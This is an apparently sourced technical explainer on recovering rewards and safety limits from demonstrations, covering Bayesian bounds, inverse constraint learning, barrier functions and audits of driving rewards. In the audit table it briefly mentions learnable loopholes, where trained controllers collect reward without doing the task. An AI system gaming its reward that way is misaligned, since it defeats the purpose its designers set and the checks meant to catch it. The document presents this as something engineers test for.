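P(reward | recordings) ∝ P(recordings | reward) × P(reward)

Bayesian inference combines a prior over rewards with the likelihood of the demonstrations to give a posterior. The likelihood usually comes from the Boltzmann-rational model. Since there are infinitely many possible rewards, a program samples them by taking a random walk through the possible reward weights, spending more time where the posterior is higher.

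A, B and C have the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities in the posterior are the same as in the prior. A million more crossings at the same rate wouldn't change this. The prior is useful because it can include knowledge that the recordings lack. For example, the earlier constraint that a can't be negative rules out C. But it is difficult to choose a prior that adds no information of its own. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, which looks neutral, can make some behaviours more probable than others before any data arrive.

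Given a sample from the posterior, an engineer can estimate how much worse a controller might be than the best one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior, scaling each so that the absolute values of its weights sum to 1.
2. For each reward, find the best possible return and subtract the return of the controller under test. This is the loss.
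3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off a high percentile, moving a little further up the list to allow for sampling error.

For 1,000 samples and the 95th percentile, the last step gives the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. This gives 95% confidence that the loss is below that value for at least 95% of the posterior.

In tests on 200 random grids, the method's bound from a single demonstration exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average and held on 98% of the grids. An older bound that works for any reward would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight.

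Their driving test, which uses a simulated highway based partly on Abbeel and Ng's, is more relevant to safety. The program ranked three controllers by the bound on their loss, using one collision-free demonstration of 100 steps. The table compares that bound with a worst-case bound, which assumes the least favourable reward possible.

| Controller | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Posterior bound |
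|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the controller that tries to hit cars above the safe one. It compares only how often each feature occurs, and the safe controller's preference for the right lane moves those frequencies further from the demonstration's than the other controller's collisions do. The posterior bound ranks all three controllers correctly because it also uses what the expert did when another car was in the way, which happened many times in the demonstration. At the crosswalk the hazard is invisible, so demonstrations there provide much less evidence.

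The main drawback is computing time, because the program has to solve the planning problem again for almost every sampled reward. The engineer also has to decide how far to trust the expert. When Brown and Niekum made 20% of the expert's actions random but configured the program for a nearly perfect expert, the bounds were often too low. Configuring it for a less reliable expert gave accurate bounds.

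### Planning for the bad cases

A bound evaluates a controller that already exists. An engineer can also build caution into the search for one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the controller that maximises:

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × (mean return over the worst cases)

Both averages are taken over the rewards in the posterior. The "worst cases" are a fixed share of those rewards, such as the 5% under which the controller does worst, and the average over them is known in finance as the conditional value at risk. Setting λ = 1 gives no weight to risk, and setting λ = 0 gives weight only to the worst cases. Averaging over the worst cases works better than using a percentile, which doesn't reflect how bad things get beyond it.

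The first experiment concerns when to repair an ageing machine. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1, the optimal plan never repairs the machine. With λ = 0, it always repairs the machine in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two before. Intermediate values give up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst 1% of cases.

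In the second experiment, a single demonstration showed a robot staying on white tiles, which suggests that red tiles are worse but not by how much. The robot then had to plan from a corner the demonstration didn't cover, where the shortest way out crossed red. When it planned for the mean reward, it took the shortcut. With λ = 0 and return measured relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely. But when the researchers kept λ = 0 and used the plain return, it crossed one red tile, because in some of the bad cases white tiles were penalized too and the longer route used more of them. Two reasonable definitions of caution therefore led to different decisions about entering red tiles.

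The optimisation is a linear programme that a laptop can solve in a few hundred seconds for problems with thousands of states, but only if the transition probabilities are known. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Obtaining the posterior still takes a lot of computation, and Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

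### Treating a written reward as evidence

Engineers often adjust a recovered reward by hand or write part of it themselves, and these numbers can be unreliable too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The posterior for the true weights w is then:

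P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(βw·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ is the list of average feature counts that the written reward produces in the designer's environment, β measures how good the designer is, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. If that environment contains no lava, the lava count is zero for every possible reward. The weight on lava then cancels out of the formula, so its posterior is the same as its prior, whatever number the designer wrote for lava.

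The experiment uses a grid with grass, dirt and a target. The designer's reward sends the robot to the target and scores dirt above grass. The test grids also contain lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava, while one that combines the posterior with cautious planning goes around it. The cautious robot also avoided lava when the designer had no feature for it and the robot had only raw sensor readings, in which lava looked unlike anything in the original grid.

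*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously: maximising the worst-case reward, either for each state or for a whole trajectory, and comparing each state with baseline features. All of them can be too cautious. Brown and colleagues object that a robot that treats every unfamiliar patch of red floor as possible lava will perform poorly in practice.

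Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead either approximate Z(w) with a sample of these rewards or run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, treating the behaviour that the written reward produces as if it were β expert demonstrations.

This method would help the car if someone had tuned its collision weight in a simulator without pedestrians, but it would help less with the pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, because parked vans are familiar.

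### Averaging the candidates

Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into those that pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, those that plan for the worst such reward, and those that average over all of them. They prefer averaging when there is no further information. They call the average of the candidate rewards the reward centroid. Because a controller's average return is linear in the reward, the controller that is optimal for the centroid also has the smallest average loss over all the candidates.

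The set of candidates is infinite, so they restrict it to a region chosen to treat all behaviours equally. The centroid then has a simple formula, up to scale:

| Assumption about the expert | Centroid for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes a, 0 if not |
| Maximum causal entropy | ln π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | ln π(a\|s) − ln (highest π in that state) |

Here π is the expert's probability of taking the action. An engineer can calculate all three by counting, without solving a planning problem or knowing the transition probabilities. If an optimal expert visits 100 states and the rarest appears in 1% of runs, about 760 runs are enough to get the centroid exactly right with 95% confidence. If the rarest state appears in only one run in 10,000, the number rises to about 76,000. The method works only for problems small enough to list every state.

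In the main experiment, the expert moves on a 10 × 10 grid, and the new environment reverses every direction, so "left" moves right. Controllers built from the centroid repeated the expert's actions as far as they could, much like a controller designed to mimic the expert's visits and actions directly. The experiment did not test whether the expert would have wanted this.

Rawat and Rust showed that the maximum-entropy centroid mispredicts behaviour in a changed environment, which is a serious weakness for safety. At the crosswalk it scores slowing at −0.1 and keeping speed at −2.3, whatever the pedestrian rate, so the controller always slows. This is fortunate, but it happens only because this driver usually slowed. A centroid from a driver who usually kept speed on a quiet street would make the car keep speed outside a school. If the expert is optimal, the estimated centroid also gives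 every action the same score in states that the recordings never reach, so braking scores no higher than accelerating there.

### Caution about the reward is not caution about collisions

A common cautious rule is to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the return lost by not taking the best action. On the quiet street, where a pedestrian steps out once in 100,000 crossings, the regrets are:

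| Reward | Regret from slowing | Regret from keeping speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0 |
| B | 3.38 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2.20 |
| Worst case | 3.38 | 2.20 |

Under this rule the car keeps its speed, because 2.20 is less than 3.38. This avoids wasting 4 seconds that would matter a great deal if B is right. Only reward C favours slowing, and it gives no weight to collisions. A car that always keeps its speed on this street has ten times as many collisions as the limit derived from the EU criterion, which is one in a million crossings.

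The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the engineer divides each reward by the sum of its absolute weights, as Brown and Niekum do, the worst-case regret is about 0.00005 for slowing and 4 for keeping speed, so the rule now selects slowing. Slowing is the safer action, but the rule selects it for a bad reason. The division makes C, which rewards delay, outweigh the other two rewards.

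None of these rules can replace the requirement itself, but they help the engineer choose among controllers that already meet it. Large disagreement among the candidates strongly suggests that the engineer needs more evidence.

### When the features are wrong

All these methods measure uncertainty by how much the candidate rewards differ. If the features omit something that influenced the expert, every candidate can be wrong in the same way, and more data will narrow the posterior without correcting the error.

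Suppose that at the 10 crossings where the driver kept speed, they could see under the van that no one was there. They slowed whenever the view was completely blocked, and their true collision weight is 1,000,000. The data have no feature for visibility, so the program treats the 10 fast crossings as risks the driver accepted. If a is fixed at 0.1, it estimates the collision weight b at 25,970, with a 95% range of about 6,500 either way. After 10,000 crossings with the same proportions, the range shrinks to about 650 either way, and the true value is still far outside it.

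On a street where pedestrians step out once in 100,000 crossings, the average penalty for keeping speed is about 0.26 under every reward in that range, compared with 0.4 for slowing. The car therefore keeps its speed whether it averages over the posterior or plans for the worst 5%. Under the driver's own weight, the average penalty for keeping speed would be 10, and the car would slow.

Omitting a feature can be as harmful in a hand-written reward as in one learned from demonstrations. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, cited by Skalse and Abate, proved that under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that lacks some relevant features can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

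The best defence is to include more features than seem necessary, since an extra feature with an uncertain weight widens the posterior so that it better reflects the real uncertainty. The raw sensor readings widened it this way in the lava experiment. It also helps to check what the recordings that the fitted model explains worst have in common. At the crosswalk, these are the 10 fast crossings, which the engineer should already have played back to the driver.

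## Recovering safety limits separately from the reward

The crosswalk recordings barely constrain the collision weight b, but an engineer can do without it by treating safety as a limit. The controller then maximises its reward, such as time saved, but must stay within the limit however much reward it loses. Inverse constraint learning infers such limits from demonstrations that respect them. It assumes that if the expert never took an available course of action that would have earned more reward, something must have forbidden it. A driver who cared only about time would never slow at the crosswalk, so a driver who gives up 4 seconds there 90 times is probably obeying a limit.

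Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of a reward and a safety limit fit the same demonstrations, so most methods take the reward as known and infer only the limit. If an engineer has already fitted the reward to those same demonstrations, it will reflect much of the limit's effect, and there may be little left to infer.

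### The constrained problem

Each step of a run now has a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 for a step that breaks the limit and 0 for any other. The task is to find the controller that does the following:

maximise the average return

while keeping the average of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … at or below ε

The limit is hard when ε = 0, meaning no run may break it. A larger ε makes the limit soft, so some runs may break it as long as the average stays low enough.

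At the crosswalk, suppose that passing the van at full speed counts as 1 toward the safety limit. The 10 fast crossings rule out a hard limit. A soft limit with ε = 0.1 fits the recordings, but the requirement allows only 0.01. If the driver kept speed only when they could see under the van, and the data include visibility, a hard limit on passing at speed with the view completely blocked fits all 100 crossings. One advantage of hard limits is that a single contrary recording refutes them, which prompts the engineer to look for a missing feature, whereas a fitted reward adjusts to fit the recording.

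### Alternating between a controller and a limit

Most methods work by trial and correction:

1. Start with no limit.
2. Train the controller that earns the highest return under the current limit.
3. Forbid states that this controller uses and the expert avoids.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the controller behaves like the expert.

Scobee and Sastry's version, for tasks with a finite number of states and no randomness, uses the maximum-entropy model. A limit gives forbidden runs a probability of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Forbidding a state that no expert visited therefore makes every demonstration more likely. If the model had given runs through that state a total probability of q, the log-likelihood of each demonstration rises by

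−ln(1 − q)

The program forbids the state with the largest gain, then the next, and stops when the gain becomes too small to matter. Without a stopping rule, it would forbid every state that the demonstrations never visited.

Malik and co-authors extended this to continuous states. A neural network gives the probability that each step is allowed, the product of these probabilities scores the whole run, and an extra term in the objective discourages unnecessary limits. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) argues that the product is too strict. A run of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be allowed, scores only 37%.

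Kim and co-authors treat the alternation as a game over several tasks that share a limit. One player trains a controller for each task to maximise reward within the limit. The other chooses the limit that, averaged over the tasks, penalises those controllers most relative to the experts. The extra tasks help because an expert who drives to a single destination leaves most of the map unvisited, and trips to other destinations show that more of it is allowed.

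These methods assume a known reward and usually a single kind of expert, but Shah and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their program groups the demonstrations by apparent preference, fits separate reward weights to each group, and forbids a state only if doing so makes the full set of demonstrations more likely. Their simulated experts all avoided water, but some preferred to walk on grass and others on rock. On a grid of 25 cells, the mean squared error of the inferred limits was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Separating the experts seems to explain little of this improvement. In a test repeated 50 times, the error was 0.023 when the program used two groups and 0.027 when it used one.

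### Using the conditions for an optimum

Chou and co-authors avoid retraining a controller in every round. In an early version, they sampled runs that had a lower cost than the expert's and obeyed all the known limits. Each of these runs must break the unknown limit somewhere, so they divided the space into cells and looked for a way to label each one safe or unsafe so that the expert stays in safe cells and every lower-cost run enters at least one unsafe cell.

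Later versions use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best point that a limit allows. If the limit is c ≤ 0, and leaving out the terms for the dynamics, they are:

slope of the return = λ × slope of c, with λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0

The multiplier λ measures how much the expert would gain by loosening the limit. It is zero wherever the expert is well inside the limit.

Suppose the driver who passes 20 metres of parked cars at 5 m/s has a reward of just −a × (time). The slope of the return is 20a/v², or 0.8a at that speed, so the driver would gain by speeding up. The conditions can hold only if there is a speed limit of exactly 5 m/s, with λ = 0.8a, so one demonstration is enough to find the limit. But the same demonstration also fitted a reward with a penalty of 0.08a × v² and no limit. If the trip became twice as urgent, a driver with the penalty would speed up to 6.3 m/s,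 while a driver with the limit would stay at 5 m/s.

Methods based on these conditions need little data, but they have usually required an exact model of the dynamics. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn the model from the demonstrations and use it to imagine violations. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, works as follows:

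1. Train a neural network on the expert's recorded steps to predict the next state.
2. Take a stretch of 24 recorded steps, change the actions at random, and predict where the new actions lead. Do this 64 times for each stretch.
3. Keep the imagined runs that earn more than the expert's actions do, counting the estimated value of the state where each run ends.
4. Train the limit to forbid the imagined runs it kept, allow the expert's steps and roughly satisfy the KKT conditions on them.

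If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, every run kept in step 3 must break the limit somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have done the same. In practice, 92% to 100% of the kept runs actually broke it, depending on the task.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed set of recordings. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the resulting controller broke the true limit.

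| Simulated robot | What the limit restricts | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed-limited | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, blocked | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

ICSDICE learned from 200,000 extra steps, some of them unsafe, while Counterfactual KKT inferred its limits from safe demonstrations alone. However, the researchers used the extra steps to train the final controllers for both methods, so Counterfactual KKT's controller was also trained on some unsafe data.

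The imagined violations and the KKT conditions correct each other's errors. For the speed-limited ant, the true limit allowed 77% of the steps in the extra data. The full method's limit allowed 68%, compared with none for a limit trained only on imagined violations and 99% for one trained only on the expert's steps.

The method depends heavily on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to match its values, violations rose on all five tasks, including from 15 to 89 on the blocked ant. The KKT conditions use the slope of the reward, and a network can match the values well and still get the slopes wrong. Training the network to match the true slopes too reduced the violations, but an engineer who has to recover the reward from demonstrations doesn't have them.

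### The learned limit marks the point of no return

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that these methods recover the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube. This set is larger than the thing the expert is avoiding, such as a wall.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is any closer, it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. A careful driver never gets that close at that speed, so the recordings can't show whether the driver is avoiding the wall or the last 25 metres before it.

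The proof has five steps:

1. An expert who never fails never enters the tube, because every run that enters it ends in failure.
2. The tube includes the failure states, so an expert who avoids the tube also avoids failure. The two limits therefore have the same best controllers, and safe demonstrations can't distinguish them.
3. Before there is any limit, a maximum-entropy controller has some chance of visiting every state.
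4. The expert has some chance of visiting every state outside the tube and no chance of visiting one inside it.
5. The best possible classifier scores each state by ln(controller's visits / expert's visits). The score is infinite inside the tube and finite outside it, so the states it forbids are exactly the tube.

Step 4 makes the strongest assumption, that the experts visit every safe state. Real experts don't, and the classifier will also forbid the safe states they miss. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many tasks make the assumption more realistic, as long as the tasks share the same dynamics and safety limit. The proof also assumes a perfect classifier and perfectly trained controllers.

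Qadri and colleagues tested the result with about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car steering round a circular obstacle. When the car could turn and change speed quickly, the inferred region nearly matched the obstacle. When the car was sluggish, the region was clearly larger and resembled the tube they had computed separately from the equations of motion. They suggest that earlier researchers believed they were recovering the obstacle because they mostly used agile robots.

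The tube depends on the vehicle. A car with the same brakes but 60% more mass can brake at only 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A limit learned from the heavy car would keep the light one 15 metres further from the wall than necessary. Qadri and colleagues show that using the light car's limit on the heavy car is safe, and at worst too cautious, if the controller plans ahead with the heavy car's own dynamics and can satisfy the limit at all. In this example, planning back from that limit correctly starts the braking at 40 metres. But a program that checks only whether the car is currently inside the forbidden region would start braking at 25 metres and hit the wall at about 12 m/s.

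It is better to state the limit in terms that carry over to other vehicles, such as the gap minus the vehicle's stopping distance. Qadri and colleagues also propose learning a limit on each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the limits forbid. This should shrink the forbidden region towards the wall, but they have not tested it.

The result is encouraging for hidden hazards because the definition of the tube allows for worst-case disturbances. If a pedestrian stepping out counts as one, passing the van at speed is inside the tube, even if nobody steps out in the recordings. This works only if the expert drives as though someone could step out at any time.

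### Learning a barrier function

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, put the tube to practical use. A controller can stay outside the tube indefinitely, and a control barrier function describes a region with just this property. The function, B, is zero or positive inside the region, and in every state some action satisfies

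rate of change of B ≥ −αB

where α is a positive constant. B can then fall only slowly as it approaches zero, and never goes below it. Engineers use such functions to guard a controller in operation.

Yang and Sibai start with a controller that ignores safety, a model of the dynamics, and safe demonstrations (60 to 150 per system, where they report the number). They infer a limit by alternation, use it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train B on the labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or another failure. ROCBF, an earlier method, treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

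| Simulated system | ROCBF | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Car | 69.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 | 17.1 | 1.5 |

The inferred labels are nearly as good as the true ones except on the quadrotor. A slower form of training reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%, which is still far too high. The results are also very sensitive to the threshold score above which a state counts as unsafe, and Yang and Sibai used different thresholds for different systems. To choose the threshold, an engineer needs test runs in which someone can recognise a failure.

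### Whether a penalty would do

Within a single environment, a soft limit is equivalent to a penalty. For the right multiplier λ, the controller that maximises the return under the limit also maximises the sum of r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the quantity being limited. Hugessen and co-authors therefore argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is sometimes enough, because it can recover r − λc directly. This is simpler than recovering the limit separately and makes training more stable.

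Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that penalties and limits generalise differently. Suppose the quickest route passes a school and earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. Either a penalty of 1.5 for passing the school or a limit that forbids it would explain this choice. If roadworks then reduce the value of the detour to 8, a car that learned the penalty takes the school route, now worth 8.5, while a car that learned the limit still takes the detour.

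Which prediction is right depends on the expert. Someone who would drive past the school to save enough time has a penalty in mind, but the engineer can't tell from recordings made before the roadworks whether the expert would do so. If a written requirement forbids the route, the engineer should use a limit regardless of what the expert would have done. A recovered penalty can in principle be converted into a limit, but this requires finding λ, which is about as hard as solving the constrained problem.

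### Results on shared benchmarks

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) provides a common set of tests, including a simulator based on recordings of traffic on German motorways. One task has a speed limit of 40 m/s and another a minimum gap of 20 metres. No one knows what limits the recorded drivers had in mind, so the demonstrations come from controllers that the researchers trained with the true limit. The table shows how often controllers that had to infer the limit broke it, and the reward they earned before breaking it.

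| Method | Broke the speed limit | Reward | Broke the minimum gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from a GAIL-style classifier | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Plain classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy (Malik and co-authors) | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Bayesian (VICRL) | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

These are poor results for limits that a person could write in one line. The lowest violation rates came from a controller that drove badly in other respects. Liu and colleagues also added demonstrations that broke the limit on a simulated robot, and violations rose significantly as the share of these demonstrations increased from 20% to 80%. This is a problem for road data if the recorded drivers habitually speed.

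SafeQIL, by Papadopoulos and Vouros, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations, without recovering an explicit limit. In unfamiliar states, the controller receives a penalty instead of the task reward, and the program uses a demonstrated state as a reference to hold down its estimate of future reward. The controller can therefore learn to return to familiar states, which a method that labels the whole run unsafe does not encourage. A person used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average safety cost per run.

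| Task | No limit | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 49 | 63 | 34 | 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392 | 5 | 29 | 0 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Push a box | 245 | 56 | 57 | 0 |

SafeQIL reduced safety violations on every task, but the human demonstrators had none. On the button and box tasks, it also earned slightly negative rewards, compared with 14.1 and 7.5 for the humans, so part of its safety came from not completing the tasks. SafeQIL also learns by acting in the environment, so training it on a physical robot could cause real violations.

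### Limits the expert had no reason to break

The main weakness of inverse constraint learning is that an expert's obedience is no evidence that a limit exists if breaking it would gain the expert nothing. In the maximum-entropy version, forbidding a state improves the fit to the demonstrations by −ln(1 − q), where q is the share of runs expected to pass through that state. This improvement is close to zero when q is small. Shah and colleagues give 0.01 to 2 as the useful range for the stopping threshold. At 0.01, the program forbids a state only if q is at least 1%, and at 2 only if q is at least 86%.

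Lowering the threshold catches more of the real limits but also adds false ones. With a threshold of 0.05, Shah and colleagues' program found about 95% of the forbidden cells, but about 13% of the cells it marked as forbidden were allowed. In one example, it marked ordinary ground as forbidden only because neither kind of expert had a reason to go there.

A skilled ultrasound operator has no reason to press harder than the image requires. If the recorded forces range from 0.5 to 5 N, they look the same whether the safe maximum is 6 N or 50 N. Most methods would infer no cap at all, because they are designed to find the smallest set of limits that explains the behaviour. The controller may then behave well until it scans a patient for whom pressing harder improves the image, and exceed the safe force.

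The benchmarks provide little evidence on this problem because they test the case where inference works best. Liu and colleagues chose their thresholds so that a controller that doesn't account for the limit gets a higher reward by breaking it.

Recording other tasks helps if breaking the limit would increase the reward in some of them. An engineer could, for example, include patients who are hard to image. Forbidding everything the expert never did would also cover the missing limits, but the controller couldn't cope with anything new. The engineer should impose limits from the written requirements directly instead of inferring them. Inference is more useful for limits that experts follow but find hard to quantify, such as how much extra distance to leave in heavy rain.

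## Testing the recovered reward directly

Hard limits rule out some behaviour, but the reward still determines what the controller does within them. An engineer can test a reward function before training any controller, because the function can score any run, including one written by hand. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that when a trained controller misbehaves, the cause may be poor training instead of the reward.

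### Pairs of runs with a known order

An ordering test uses two runs, one of which a requirement ranks above the other. The engineer computes the return of each run, and the reward fails if the worse run's return is at least as high as the better run's. For the crosswalk, an obvious pair is a run in which the car slows and passes safely and a run in which it keeps its speed and hits a pedestrian.

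| Reward | Slows, no collision | Keeps speed, collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −25,970 | Pass |
| B | −4 | −61,970 | Pass |
| C | +2.2 | 0 | Pass |

C passes even though it gives collisions no weight. It scores the safe run higher only because that run is slower and C rewards delay. The two runs should differ in only one respect. If both cars lose the same amount of time and one hits a pedestrian, the collision lowers the score by 25,970 under A, by 61,970 under B and not at all under C, so C fails. A second pair, with no collision in either run and 4 seconds more delay in one, shows that C rewards delay.

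The easiest way to make such a pair is to copy a recorded run and change one thing. For the ultrasound robot, an engineer could take a good scan and raise the contact force to 12 N for one second, which breaks the 10 N cap. A reward with no force feature will score the two scans equally and so fail the test.

Both runs should also start and end in the same state, because potential-based shaping can otherwise change which run scores higher without changing which controller is best. In the earlier catheter example, a clip that stops while the catheter touches the wall includes the bonus for contact but not the deduction that cancels it, so the reward might fail a test on that clip even if it is correct.

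*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) automates an ordering test for rewards that language models write. It checks whether successful runs score higher than failed ones, which avoids training a controller for every candidate. But successful and failed runs usually differ in many ways, so a reward like C could pass if the successful runs were also slower.

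*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a graded version, the trajectory alignment coefficient. When there are no ties, it is the share of pairs on which the reward's ranking matches a person's, minus the share on which it doesn't, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the paper's example, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

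In a study of 11 people with reinforcement learning experience, the coefficient helped participants choose between two rewards for a simulated creature that needs food and water. They picked the one that trained better controllers 65% of the time from the formulas alone, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a similar coefficient to discard most of a language model's candidate rewards for a racing game before training on the rest.

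An average is the wrong summary for safety requirements because it doesn't show which pairs are wrong. The driving reward scores 0.67 and gets only one pair wrong, but that pair concerns the risk of a crash. An engineer should treat every pair whose order a requirement fixes as pass or fail, and use the coefficient only for preferences.

### How much delay a collision is worth

A and B both pass the two one-difference pairs, but they weigh collisions very differently. One collision is as bad as about 260,000 seconds of delay under A and about 62,000 under B. If the engineer requires at least 100,000, only A passes. When the reward is a neural network with no separate weights for delay and collisions, the engineer can find this number by adding delay to the safe run until its return matches that of the run with the collision. The engineer needs to check the signs first, because a reward with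 a = −1 and b = −100,000 has the right ratio but rewards collisions.

The threshold for b/a should come from a safety requirement, such as a limit of one collision in a million crossings. At a pedestrian rate p, a controller that maximises the average return slows when pb > 4a, or equivalently when b/a > 4/p. A threshold of 100,000 seconds makes the car slow wherever someone steps out more than once in 25,000 crossings. On a street just below that rate, the car would keep its speed and have 40 times as many collisions as the limit allows. To meet the limit on every street, the reward would have to count a collision as at least 4 million seconds, or 46 days, of delay. Both A and B fall far short of this.

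Another way to set the threshold is with money. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in a currency, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose one collision in ten is fatal and an hour of delay is worth $20. If we count only deaths, a collision is as bad as 58,000 hours of delay. Under Reward A, it is as bad as 72 hours, or about $1,440.

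### The 2021 audit of driving rewards

The best-known application of these tests is the audit by Knox and colleagues. Their finding that 13 of 19 publications rewarded a style of driving came from the first of eight checks. They examined ten of the publications in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning. Knox and colleagues meant the checks for hand-written rewards, but suggest that they could partly evaluate learned ones too. The last column of the table adapts the checks to a reward recovered from demonstrations.

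| Check | What to look for | In a recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a style of driving instead of an outcome | Features that record the expert's habits, such as keeping to the middle of the lane |
| Preference order | A run that people agree is worse scores higher | Same test |
| Indifference points | The reward accepts more risk than people would | Same test, and more important because the recordings barely constrain the collision weight |
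| Learnable loopholes | Controllers find a way to collect reward without doing the task | Mostly needs a trained controller, but an engineer can score suspected loopholes by hand |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | A requirement that none of the features measures |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Overlapping features, whose separate weights are then unreliable |
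| Trial-and-error design | Someone adjusted the reward until the controller looked right | Someone refitted with new features, scales or priors until the controller looked right |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the discount factor, time step or ending conditions | The same, plus the assumed model of the expert |

The preference check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards were specified in enough detail for the calculation, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. This happens when a reward gives credit for progress and the penalty for a collision is too small to cancel it.

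The indifference test measures how much risk a reward accepts. The engineer finds the chance of success p at which attempting the trip is exactly as good as staying parked:

p × (return from success) + (1 − p) × (return from a crash) = return from staying parked

With Muslimani and colleagues' returns of 10, −50 and 0, p is 5/6, so one crash for every five successful trips is acceptable under the reward. Counting the half-trip before each crash, this is one crash per 5.5 trip lengths, or every 55 km if the trip is 10 km long. For the threshold to be 500,000 km between crashes, the crash return would have to be about −500,000 instead of −50.

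None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious one would still have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

Some researchers deliberately keep the collision penalty low. A controller that learns by trial and error drives badly at first, so with a large penalty it may learn to stay still, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the controller improves. The problem should be milder with a recovered reward, because the demonstrations used to recover it can also give the controller a competent start.

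These research rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but checking had not advanced much when Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) surveyed driving rewards again in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They found that most rewards add their terms together, and that the simplest collision penalties are the same for a minor bump and a high-speed impact with a pedestrian. The only validation method they could find was Knox and colleagues' manual checks, and they called for an automatic one.

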